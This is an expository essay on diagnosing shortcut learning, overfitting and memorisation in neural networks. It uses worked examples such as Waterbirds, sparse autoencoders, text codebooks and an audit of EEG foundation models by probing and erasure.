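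A benchmark that works well for one kind of shortcut may be a poor guide to another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, and that some benchmarks are not meaningful measures of a method. The later results of Li, Kumar and Pathak disagree in the same way. Training twice raised the second figure by more than 4 points on satellite images but lowered it by more than 8 on CelebA. Balancing the classes raised it by 18 points on CelebA and lowered it slightly on satellite images. An average over the five datasets would hide these differences. Bell and colleagues advise designers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. To do this, designers need some idea of the cue involved.

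## Using descriptive latent variables to locate the fault

Two networks can have the same average accuracy but need different repairs. A designer can tell them apart by grouping the examples according to something other than the label, such as the background of each photograph, and comparing the errors in each group. This requires a description of each example, but often no new data or retraining.

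### The procedure

1. Choose variables that describe the examples and that a network might use instead of the intended feature, such as the background, the hospital or the length of a text.
2. Obtain the value of each variable for every training and test example.
3. Tabulate accuracy for each combination of label and variable, separately for training and test examples.
4. Test whether the errors depend on the variable more than chance would explain.
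5. If they do, judge whether the link between the variable and the label will persist where the network will be used.

It is best to choose the variables before looking at the errors, because anyone who studies wrong answers for long enough will find something that many of them share.

### Three networks with the same score

Suppose three networks have to tell cows from camels, and the variable is the background, grass or sand. Of 1,000 test pictures, 900 are aligned (cows on grass, camels on sand) and 100 are conflicting. The training pictures have the same mix. Each network has an average test accuracy of 91.1 per cent.

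| Network | Training, aligned | Training, conflicting | Test, aligned | Test, conflicting | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 20% | 99% | 20% | Shortcut |
| B | 100% | 100% | 91.1% | 91.1% | Overfitting |
| C | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | Neither |

Network A classifies 891 aligned and 20 conflicting test pictures correctly. It does equally badly on conflicting pictures whether or not it trained on them, so it has not memorised them. Network B has memorised its sample, and its errors don't depend on the background. Network C's errors depend neither on the background nor on whether the picture was in its training set. The network may be too small for the task, or some of the labels may be wrong.

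The designer has to sort by label and background together, because network A's fault appears only in combinations of the two. If cows and camels are equally common, the network is right 91.1 per cent of the time on cows, on camels, on grass and on sand.

Sorting by background alone can also suggest that the background causes errors when it does not. Suppose a network recognises 95 per cent of camels and 75 per cent of cows, whatever the background. If 90 per cent of the pictures with grass show cows and 90 per cent of those with sand show camels, its accuracy is 77 per cent on grass and 93 per cent on sand. The accuracy is lower on grass because the network is worse at recognising cows, and most of the pictures with grass show cows.

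For step 4, the difference in accuracy between two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ independent examples has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{A(1-A)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy on both groups together. In the example this is 3 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could be chance. Network A's gap is 79 points. A designer who tests 20 irrelevant variables at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect one false alarm. A simple safeguard is to divide the threshold by the number of variables.

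Step 5 depends on where the link comes from and where the network will be used. If a share $q$ of the pictures in use conflict, network A's accuracy will be $0.99 - 0.79q$, which is 95 per cent if 5 per cent of the pictures conflict and 59.5 per cent if half of them do. Networks B and C stay at 91.1 per cent in either case. Network A therefore has the highest average accuracy of the three on a farm where the animals nearly always stand on their usual ground, and the lowest in a zoo.

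An attacker may also have planted the link. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts backdoor attacks as a kind of shortcut. The attacker adds a few training pictures with a small coloured patch, all with the same label, and the network learns to give that label whenever the patch appears. The attacker can then break the link at any time by putting the patch on a picture that belongs under a different label.

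### Waterbirds: a shortcut with memorised exceptions

Real networks often combine the faults of networks A and B. The standard example uses the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so they knew the background of every picture. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95 per cent of waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of landbirds are on land. In the test set, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds, which gives enough pictures of birds on the unusual background to measure accuracy on them. The average test accuracies below are weighted to match the training mix.

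The team trained a ResNet-50 in three ways and recorded its accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

| Training | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 300 passes through the data | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped after one pass | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

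After one pass, the network was much like network A and failed on the worst group in both training and test. After 300 passes it classified every training picture correctly, including the exceptions, so a table of training errors alone would not have shown a designer any fault. In the test, it still got 40 per cent of the worst group wrong. It must have learned something about the birds, since 60 per cent correct is far better than 6.7 per cent, but it had also memorised many of the exceptions.

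*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the accuracy of another ResNet-50 on all four groups. The group sizes in the table are from *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024).

| Group | Training pictures | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 97.34% | 96.98% | 0.36 |
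| Landbird on water | 184 | 47.83% | 35.68% | 12.15 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.64% | 56.98% | 12.66 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 97.63% | 96.26% | 1.37 |

This network memorised less. In the test, it was 61 points worse on landbirds over water than on landbirds over land, and 50 points of that difference were already there in training. The shortcut therefore accounts for most of the shortfall, and memorisation for the extra 12 points. The similar gap for waterbirds on land is less certain. With only 56 training pictures, the standard error is 6 to 7 points, so it is just possible that the gap is due to chance.

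Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, suggest that a network relies on the background and memorises the exceptions, instead of learning to recognise the birds, because training favours the solution that requires the least memorising. For example, if some birds are small or hard to identify, the look of the bird might give the right answer for only 80 per cent of the training pictures. A network that relies on the bird would have to memorise the other 959 pictures, while one that relies on the background would have to memorise only the 240 exceptions.

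They made this precise for a simple linear classifier with many noise inputs, which it can use to memorise individual examples. With enough of these inputs, training ends at the solution that fits every example with the smallest sum of squared weights, $\lVert w \rVert^2$. For solutions that ignore one of the two features, they proved that

$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}} \rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}.$$

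Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $n_{\min}$ the number of exceptions, $\sigma^2$ the strength of the noise inputs, and each $\gamma$ a constant. The first bound applies to the best solution that relies on the shortcut, and the second to every solution that relies on the core feature. The first grows with the number of exceptions and the second with the number of training examples, so the shortcut solution has the smaller norm if exceptions are rare enough. The theorem about test errors assumes that at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, far fewer than in Waterbirds, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it for that dataset.

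Experiments support it too. On CelebA, the team gave extra weight to the rare groups in training. The smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6 per cent, while the largest networks, which could fit every training picture, had errors above 60 per cent. In artificial data, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group once the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise or made aligned and conflicting examples equally common. Cutting every Waterbirds group to the size of the smallest had a similar effect, although it left less than 5 per cent of the pictures.

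The explanation assumes that the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a network may also prefer a shortcut because the intended rule is more complex. This second reason is closer to what Hermann and colleagues call availability.

### Records, annotations and written rules

Few designers can set the background of every picture, so most have to get their variables elsewhere. Recorded metadata, such as the hospital, the scanner model or the date, takes almost no effort to collect. But it covers only what someone thought to record, and we can't tell from an entry for "hospital" which visible difference between hospitals the network uses.

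People can annotate anything they can see, such as gender in CelebA, but this is slow and expensive for its 162,770 training pictures. For text, a written rule is cheaper. Sagawa and colleagues, who made Waterbirds, also studied MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference in which one of the labels is "contradiction". Contradictions often contain a negation, so they marked every pair whose second sentence contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". BERT was right on 82.5 per cent of test pairs overall but only 65.7 per cent of the worst group, although it had fitted at least 99.9 per cent of every group in training. Anyone can repeat such a rule exactly, but it misses negations that are not on the list, such as "none" and "hardly".

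A related variable can sometimes stand in for the right one. In another CelebA experiment, the same team used a training method that concentrates on the worst group. They replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as glasses. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent when the method used gender itself and 37.8 per cent with ordinary training.

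Errors in the descriptive variable can distort a diagnosis, especially in small groups. Suppose an annotator records the wrong background for 8 per cent of the 1,000 pictures of cows and camels. This moves 72 of the 900 aligned pictures into the conflicting group and 8 of the 100 conflicting pictures out of it. Network A gets nearly all of those 72 pictures right, so its accuracy on the conflicting group appears to be 55 per cent instead of 20. Its accuracy on the aligned group barely changes because that group is much larger. It therefore makes sense to recheck the variable by hand in the small groups.

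Where annotation is too expensive, Chakraborty and colleagues infer groups from the network. They compute an attribution map for each picture, cluster similar maps, and combine the clusters with the labels. Retraining networks with these groups improved performance on the worst group. But the clusters have no names, so a designer has to work out what the pictures in each one share before judging whether the link will persist.

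### Variational autoencoders

Other methods search the data for variables that nobody has listed. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) trains an encoder to reduce each picture to a few numbers (10 or 32 in the experiments) and a decoder to rebuild the picture from them. Training also pushes the numbers to vary independently, in the hope that each will track one property, such as brightness or orientation.

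The team ranks the numbers by how strongly they are linked to the label, using either the Wasserstein distance or the total weight that a simple classifier gives each number when predicting the label. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values for one class would have to move, on average, to match those for another. The team then varies a high-ranking number from its lowest to its highest value, keeps the others fixed, and decodes the results into a series of pictures. A person judges from these whether the property that changes is a valid feature or a shortcut.

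| Dataset | Cue | Rank by distance | Rank by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof (genuine and faked speech) | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Colored MNIST (coloured digits) | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Lemon Quality | Zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

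In each case, the judge would have found the cue among the top three numbers. Close-ups tended to show bad lemons and distant shots good ones, so a classifier could judge quality by the zoom. As far as the team knows, this result was new. The method can also find cues that have no fixed location in the picture. On CelebA, heatmaps of a standard network highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, which did not make the gender shortcut obvious.

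Researchers already knew most of these cues, so the experiments are weaker evidence of how often a judge would recognise an unfamiliar one. The method also has trouble with the data it is needed for, because it can separate properties cleanly only if they vary independently, and a shortcut depends on two properties occurring together. In the COVID-19 pictures, the number that controlled the patient's position also changed the look of the lungs. Because the method describes each picture with so few numbers, it may also lose small details, such as a metal token on an X-ray.

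A strong link in the data does not mean that a particular network uses the cue. The designer still has to go back to step 3 and tabulate the network's errors.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can supply thousands of candidate variables at once. It turns a network's activations $x$ into a long list $z$, with nearly all entries zero, and rebuilds them as $\hat{x}$. One common version minimises

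$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ forces more entries of $z$ to zero. To name an entry for text, a language model can compare passages that activate it strongly with passages that don't, and describe the difference. A second check is to have a language model mark new passages for the described property and see whether its marks match the entry's values.

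*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) applies this to image collections. The method trains the autoencoder on activations from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions, and then sorts the entries for each class into targets, which are essential for recognising the class, and context. For the class "leatherback sea turtle" in ImageNet, the shell is a target, and a beach or open water is context. The beach also counts as a bias, because about 75 per cent of the pictures show one and only 15 per cent were taken underwater.

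To separate targets from context, they mask the part of the picture where an entry is active and measure how much CLIP's confidence in the class falls. They also mask everything else and measure how much confidence remains. Entries with a high average on these two measures are targets. Among the rest, an entry is a bias if its average activation for the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean of the context entries.

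The procedure needs no human annotation, and it recovered the background bias in Waterbirds. But it depends on CLIP to identify what is essential. If CLIP recognised turtles partly by the beach, masking the beach would lower CLIP's confidence, and the method could classify the beach as a target. The bias threshold is also relative to the other entries for the class, so it doesn't show whether a link is strong enough to mislead a network.

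Sparse autoencoders are less useful if the designer already has a cue in mind. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss an evaluation on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's entries did no better than classifiers that used the original activations. This is unsurprising, because the entries are computed from the activations and can't contain more information than they do. Peng and colleagues argue that the strength of these autoencoders is finding properties nobody specified in advance. A designer who already suspects that the network relies on the background should therefore annotate some backgrounds and train a simple classifier to label the rest.

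Two technical problems limit the search. One is that an autoencoder set to use the wrong number of entries can mix features that tend to occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested autoencoders on artificial data with 50 known features, about 11 of which were active at a time. An autoencoder set to use 11 entries recovered the features exactly, but at 5 or 18 it mixed them. Nobody knows the right number for real data, and an autoencoder could easily mix the birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. The other problem, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns, is that a search through thousands of entries will turn up many accidental correlations with any target. If 10,000 entries have nothing to do with a network's errors, a 5 per cent significance threshold will still flag about 500 of them.

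### Codebooks for text

A short name such as "aggressive tone" may mean different things to different readers. Social scientists deal with this by writing a codebook, which defines each property precisely enough for independent readers to label the same documents the same way. *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) adapts this practice to text features.

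They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two readers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The correction matters for rare features. If two readers each find a feature in 5 per cent of texts and agree on 95 per cent of all texts, chance alone would give 90.5 per cent agreement, and $\kappa$ is only 0.47. Wang, Xu and Yang require at least 0.70.

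They also want features that do not restate the label. An earlier method for recognising sports news produced the feature "mention of athlete or sports team", which had a correlation of 0.94 with the label. This feature would be useless as a descriptive variable because there would be hardly any conflicting examples to put in the table.

One language model proposes features by comparing pairs of similar texts with different labels and writing definitions that would explain the difference. Some definitions are patterns that a program can search for, such as a final game score. Others are instructions for reading a text, which two models from different companies apply independently. A feature stays if the two models agree well enough and it improves a classifier's predictions on texts set aside for this purpose.

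Over ten tasks, the resulting classifiers had an average accuracy of 0.708, with both classes counted equally, compared with 0.707 for the earlier method and 0.790 for a classifier that could use unnamed features. The gap with the latter was largest for deceptive reviews (0.600 against 0.870), where much of the signal is in tone and context. However, the definitions were much clearer than the earlier method's. When people applied them to texts from two of the tasks, $\kappa$ was 0.69 and 0.68, compared with 0.27 and 0.45 for the earlier method.

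Agreement between two language models can overstate how clear a definition is, because both may overlook the same problems. On five features that required reading science and technology news, the models had an average $\kappa$ of 0.75 and people only 0.39. A designer should therefore have people check at least a sample.

A table can be unreliable even when $\kappa$ is 0.70. If both readers make errors independently and at the same rate, that rate is at most $(1-\sqrt{\kappa})/2$, or about 8 per cent. An 8 per cent error rate was enough to make network A's accuracy on conflicting pictures look like 55 per cent instead of 20. The search is also fairly slow, taking 3 to 10 hours for 1,000 texts, and costs 5 to 15 dollars.

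### A name is not a measurement

People name the variables a model infers, and the names may not fit. Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates this with models of how people shop. Economists may explain purchases by an unobserved quantity they call utility, but that quantity may not match what people want. Suppose people prefer cold drinks on warm days and the data omit the temperature. The model may attribute this preference to something else that happened to vary with the temperature. It can then predict purchases well and still be wrong about what people value.

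The same can happen with an autoencoder. A number that a judge has named "background" may also change with the bird's colour, and someone reading a table based on it could then blame the wrong feature.

Steinhardt calls a model mis-specified if no setting of its parameters matches the true relationship, and illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a curve. Take $y = x^2$ with no noise at all and with inputs spread evenly over an interval from $a$ to $b$. The line with the smallest average squared error has slope $a + b$, so the best lines on two neighbouring intervals are

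$$y = x - \tfrac{1}{6} \;\text{ on } [0,1], \qquad y = 3x - \tfrac{13}{6} \;\text{ on } [1,2].$$

The slope is 1 on the first interval and 3 on the second. The first line is off by at most 1/6 within its own interval, but at $x = 2$ it predicts about 1.83 instead of 4.

This is not overfitting, because there is no noise to fit and a million more points between 0 and 1 would leave the slope at 1. A same-source test, using new points from that interval, would show no gap between training and test accuracy.

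The remedy may also differ from that for a shortcut. A network that goes by grass may learn to recognise cows if the designer adds enough cows on sand. Adding points from the second interval does not fix the line, because no straight line follows the curve. The best single line for both intervals, $y = 2x - \tfrac{2}{3}$, is still off by as much as 2/3. If a network does badly even on a balanced training set, it may be too restricted to represent the right rule. Large networks can easily fit a parabola, so this is mainly a risk for small or heavily penalised ones, and for autoencoders that reduce a picture to ten numbers.

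Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred quantity by whether it leads to good predictions in many different situations, including ones in which someone intervenes. For a variable named "background", the designer could check that it correctly identifies the background in pictures from another source. The variable should also change when someone replaces the background and stay the same when someone replaces the bird.

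### Cues nobody described

The table can reveal a shortcut only if the designer has a variable for it. Suppose the photographs of cows and camels also carry a photographer's signature, which points to the wrong animal in 10 per cent of the pictures for each combination of animal and background. A network that relies on the signature might be right 99 per cent of the time when the signature points to the right animal and 20 per cent when it doesn't. Its accuracy would then be 91.1 per cent for every combination of label and background, in both training and test, so its table would be identical to network C's. The verdict "neither" therefore means only that memorisation and the background do not explain the errors.

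The table also fails if a cue and the label always go together. In the COVID-19 collections whose positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, there were no conflicting examples to tabulate. Choi and Lim make this objection to methods that look for groups of errors in a test set, and it is a good reason to examine the training data too. A variable that matches the label perfectly is a warning sign even if the network makes no errors.

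Even a clear pattern in the errors may have a different cause from the one it suggests. For example, pictures taken on sand might also be brighter, and the network might be responding to the brightness rather than the sand. To find out, the designer can replace the sand while keeping the brightness the same, or erase the background from the network's activations.

Autoencoders and language models lengthen the list of candidate variables, but both miss some. A sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP can find only what CLIP encodes, and a codebook contains only what someone can put into words. The faint patterns behind many adversarial examples are invisible to people and unlikely to appear on any such list.

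## Finding out what the network encodes, uses and memorises

Sorting errors by background or hospital shows where a network goes wrong. To find out what it has learned about the examples it gets right, the designer has to look at the activations. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and four universities, is a good example because it compares networks with a catalogue of features that experts had already defined.

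An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Over several decades, clinicians and neuroscientists have devised measurements to describe these recordings, such as the power of the signal between 8 and 13 cycles per second, the jaggedness of the trace, and how closely the signals at two electrodes follow each other. The study's catalogue contains 63 of these measurements.

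The networks are three foundation models, CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM, which learned from large collections of unlabelled recordings without being given the catalogue. The researchers tested each model on recognising major depression, detecting stress, scoring sleep stages, detecting seizures in the Siena collection, and sorting recordings in the small TUSL collection. For each task, they used the labels to train only the last step, a linear classifier. Three models, five tasks and 63 features make 945 combinations.

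### Step one: probe

For each combination, the researchers trained a probe on each of the model's 12 layers. Each probe predicts the feature's value as a weighted sum of the layer's 200 activations. Its score is its $R^2$ on recordings not used to train it.

A feature counted as encoded if the best layer's probe scored at least 0.04 and beat two control probes by at least 0.01. One control was trained to predict feature values shuffled among the recordings, and the other to predict random numbers. A probe that can score well on either task is fitting noise.

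The models encoded the feature in 847 of the 945 combinations, or 89.6 per cent. The threshold is low, since a probe that misses 96 per cent of the variation can pass, but the features that describe frequencies scored far above it, typically 0.7 to 0.85. The best layer also had to beat the second-best by 0.002, so a feature that two layers encode equally well would fail even if it were easy to read. The other 98 combinations therefore don't show that the information was missing.

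### Step two: erase

To find out whether a model uses a feature, the researchers deleted it from the best layer and let the rest of the network run as usual. Let $h$ be the layer's activations and $\mu$ their average. The covariance between the activations and the feature's values picks out one or more directions in the activations, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. The edited activations are

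$$h' = h - UU^\top (h - \mu),$$

which keeps everything except the part of $h$ that lies along those directions. The loss in performance is $\Delta = M(\text{original}) - M(\text{edited})$, where $M$ is the AUC for tasks with two classes and macro-F1 for the others.

The study counts a feature as used if the model encodes it, the loss on test recordings is reliably above zero after correcting for testing 63 features at once, and that loss is larger than the loss from deleting random directions. The researchers also repeated the erasure with shuffled feature values and with random numbers, and checked whether a new probe could still read the feature afterwards. They recorded these results, but a feature did not have to pass these checks to count as used.

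By this standard, the models used the feature in 648 combinations (68.6 per cent) and encoded it without demonstrably using it in 199 (21.1 per cent). All three models used 50 of the 63 features on at least two tasks. Probing alone would have overstated the number of used features by almost a third.

### Step three: compare

The last step measures how much of a model's performance the designer's features can reproduce. For each model and task, the researchers trained a logistic regression on only the features that the model used. They trained another on random numbers, with the same number of columns, to serve as the floor. The closure ratio is

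$$\text{closure} = \frac{M(\text{designer's features}) - M(\text{random})}{M(\text{network}) - M(\text{random})}.$$

If the network scores 0.90, random features score 0.50 and the designer's features score 0.82, the ratio is $0.32/0.40 = 0.8$, so the designer's features recover 80 per cent of the network's advantage over random features. A ratio above 1 would mean the designer's features did better than the network.

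| Task | CSBrain | CBraMod | LaBraM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.974 | 0.995 | 1.012 | 0.99 |
| Sleep stages | 0.915 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.94 |
| Siena (seizures) | 0.688 | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.81 |
| TUSL | 0.527 | 0.685 | 0.770 | 0.66 |
| Stress | 0.680 | 0.547 | 0.451 | 0.56 |

The average ratio over all 15 cells is 0.793. Only LaBraM on depression has a ratio above 1, with an AUC of 0.989 for the designer's features and 0.984 for the network. The researchers attribute this difference to noise in the test sample, so it is best read as a tie.

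### What erasure removes by accident

The figure of 68.6 per cent is weaker evidence of use than it appears, because erasing one feature also removes part of any feature correlated with it. If two features have a correlation of $r$, a linear probe can recover at most $1 - r^2$ of the variation in one after every linear trace of the other is deleted. Suppose a network uses the power in one frequency band and ignores a ratio that has a correlation of 0.8 with it. Erasing the ratio leaves at most 36 per cent of the variation in band power linearly recoverable. The network's performance will probably fall, and the study would count the ratio as used.

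Several groups of features in the catalogue have correlations above 0.8. The researchers checked for double counting by keeping only the most influential feature from each group, and the totals for each family of features hardly changed. This shows that frequency features matter as a family, but it does not show which feature in a group the network uses. A designer who needs to know this can erase only the part of the ratio that the band power does not predict. If performance still falls, the network uses something specific to the ratio.

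Two results suggest that some erasures removed far more than the named feature. On the Siena recordings, LaBraM used all 63 features, and the typical loss was nearly the same for every family of features, between 0.021 and 0.030, as one would expect if many of the erasures removed much the same information. On TUSL, erasing any one of several features reduced LaBraM's score from 0.700 to about 0.171. A classifier trained on random numbers scored 0.398, so these erasures probably broke the network.

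The random directions are also a fairly easy control to beat. Most features take up to six directions out of 200, and six random directions contain on average only 3 per cent of the variance in the activations. The activations tend to vary a lot along directions chosen by covariance with a feature, so deleting those directions does more damage than deleting random ones, whatever they represent. Directions chosen using shuffled feature values also tend to have high variance, which makes them the better control, but a feature did not have to beat that control.

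The significance tests treat every stretch of recording as independent, although one person supplies many. The 8,700 half-minute stretches in the sleep test add up to 72.5 hours, or about ten nights. The true margins of error are therefore wider, as they are when a study includes several X-rays from each patient.

Erasure can also miss a feature that the network uses. It removes only the information that a weighted sum can extract, so a network may still recover the feature in a more complicated way. A network with two interchangeable cues may perform just as well when either one is erased.

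### A stronger baseline and the unexplained remainder

Random numbers carry no information, so the closure ratio counts all of the catalogue's improvement over guessing. The researchers also tested a simpler set of features, the power in five standard frequency bands, but did not use it in the ratio. The table gives the results for CSBrain.

| Task | Random numbers | Five bands | Features CSBrain used | CSBrain |
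|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (AUC) | 0.477 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| Sleep stages (macro-F1) | 0.191 | 0.661 | 0.741 | 0.792 |
| Siena (AUC) | 0.512 | 0.881 | 0.817 | 0.955 |
| TUSL (macro-F1) | 0.268 | 0.693 | 0.618 | 0.932 |
| Stress (AUC) | 0.481 | 0.686 | 0.693 | 0.794 |

On depression, the five bands alone nearly match the network, so the high closure ratio is weak evidence about the other 58 features. The sleep results are better evidence for the catalogue, because the features that the models used still recover between 61 and 79 per cent of the remaining advantage when the five bands replace random numbers as the floor.

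On Siena and TUSL, the five bands did better than the larger set for all three models. The larger set contains more information in most cases, so the simple classifier probably overfitted. TUSL has only 109 training recordings, and the full catalogue expands to 328 columns. The low closure ratios on these tasks therefore understate what the designer's features can do. Replacing the features LaBraM used with the five bands raises its ratio on TUSL from 0.770 to about 0.98.

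The choice of features from the catalogue also matters less than one might expect. Replacing the features a model used with a random selection of the same size lowered the ratio by only 0.05 to 0.15. The study reports this drop for every cell, but that can't be right for LaBraM on Siena, where the model used the whole catalogue, so no other selection of that size exists.

These objections don't account for all of the remainder. On the stress task, CBraMod has an AUC of 0.884, while the catalogue's best feature set reaches only 0.723. The network may use a signal that nobody has named, or it may combine known features in a way that a weighted sum can't. It could also be using an artefact, since EEG electrodes pick up eye movements and muscle tension, which may change when someone does mental arithmetic under pressure. The designer can start by training a more flexible classifier on the same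 63 features. If that closes the gap, the network is probably combining known features in a new way rather than using a new feature.

A ratio near 1 doesn't show that the features are sound either. If a clinic had recorded its depressed patients with noisier equipment, the noise would affect the power in the frequency bands. The network and the catalogue could then both score well because of the noise rather than the depression.

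### Memorisation and reliance on single directions

The EEG audit looks for features that someone has defined, but a network may also have stored individual training examples. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues looked for signs of this by deleting single directions one after another and measuring how quickly performance fell. A single direction is the activation of one unit or a fixed combination of several units.

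The reasoning was that a network with a general rule can apply it to many examples, whereas a network that memorises has to store something separate for each one. The memorising network should therefore need more of its capacity and be harmed more by losing part of it. Networks that had to memorise wrong labels were indeed more sensitive to such losses and to random noise in their activations.

Wrong labels are an artificial case, so the team also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical data. The five that did best on new pictures, relative to their training performance, withstood the deletions better than the five that did worst. This supports the idea, but comparing the extremes doesn't show how reliable the sign is for an ordinary network. No absolute level of sensitivity indicates memorisation either, so a designer needs similar networks for comparison.

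When clean test data exist, the gap between training and test accuracy is a more direct measure of overfitting than a sign inside the network. An internal sign is more useful when there are no clean test data, as can happen with language models.

### Networks that represent training examples

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied memorisation in a network small enough to draw. Its inputs have 10,000 features, each of which is absent 99.9 per cent of the time. The network has to compress an input $x$ into just two numbers, $h = Wx$, and then rebuild it as

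$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two numbers cannot represent 10,000 features exactly. Because few features are present at once, however, the network can place several of them in the same space at different angles and tolerate some interference. Researchers call this superposition.

With a small training set, the training examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon in the two-dimensional space, one at each corner, while the features formed no clear pattern. With a large training set, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest.

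To follow the change, the team measured how much of the space each training example had to itself. For example $i$, with hidden values $h_i$ and direction $\hat h_i$, this is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i \cdot h_j)^2}.$$

If $T$ examples form a regular polygon in two dimensions, each has a value of $2/T$, which is 0.4 for five examples and 0.02 for 100. The same formula applied to features gives low values when the training set is small, and high values for the five chosen features when it is large.

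Between these two regimes, the arrangement was messy and the error on new examples rose before it fell again, a pattern known as double descent. In the early part of this range, adding data makes the network worse, which is an exception to the rule that more data from the same source reduces overfitting.

The team published two replications with the paper. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, found the same three regimes, but the network began to represent features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and neither he nor the team could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, found double descent with fewer features and in several other set-ups.

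Jermyn also found that changing the penalty on large weights did not affect how large the training set had to be before the network switched to features. The best predictor was how often each feature appeared. The switch came after roughly ten appearances, or about 10,000 examples when each feature was present once in 1,000. Duplicated examples can also displace features. When one example appeared five times among 30,000, it took one of the five places that would otherwise have gone to features.

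Henighan and colleagues call their account of memorisation naive and leave open whether it applies to real networks. A further reason for caution is that in the autumn of 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. According to the extracts in *I Can See Everything*, a review of his claims and the reactions to them, preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of neurons' outputs) have one main job.

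If this is right, large models may not pack their features, or their memorised examples, together as the toy network does, though that would not contradict the toy results. It also complicates the test by Morcos and colleagues. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises another of Goodfire's findings, that removing the weakest 92 per cent of certain neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. If a few strongly active neurons largely determine the output for each input, deleting one could do a lot of damage even in a model that has memorised little.

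Some people at OpenAI called Goodfire's work a historic advance, while some interpretability researchers were much less impressed. *I Can See Everything* judges it a solid contribution that is in some ways overstated.

### Explanations and unsuspected cues

Many designers examine explanations of individual answers, hoping to spot a strange cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this approach on networks in which they had planted faults. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every training picture of one class.

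They then confirmed that the network had learned to use the cue. They added the cue to pictures that the network had not assigned to the chosen class, and measured the share that it now assigned to that class. They classed a network as faulty if this share was above 85 per cent, and as sound if it was below 10 per cent for every cue.

Besides attribution maps, the team tested TCAV, which measures how strongly the output responds to a concept the user supplies, and a method that ranks the training examples that most influenced an answer.

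When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at pictures that contained it, the attribution maps highlighted it, but they often did so for sound networks too. The table shows how similar the maps for dog pictures with a tag were to a map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Attribution method | Faulty network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
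| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With plain gradients, the sound network looked slightly more suspicious than the faulty one. The methods separated faulty networks from sound ones better on hand X-rays, where the faulty networks scored 0.65 to 0.81 and the sound ones 0.46 to 0.61. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, and TCAV missed it even when the team tested for it specifically.

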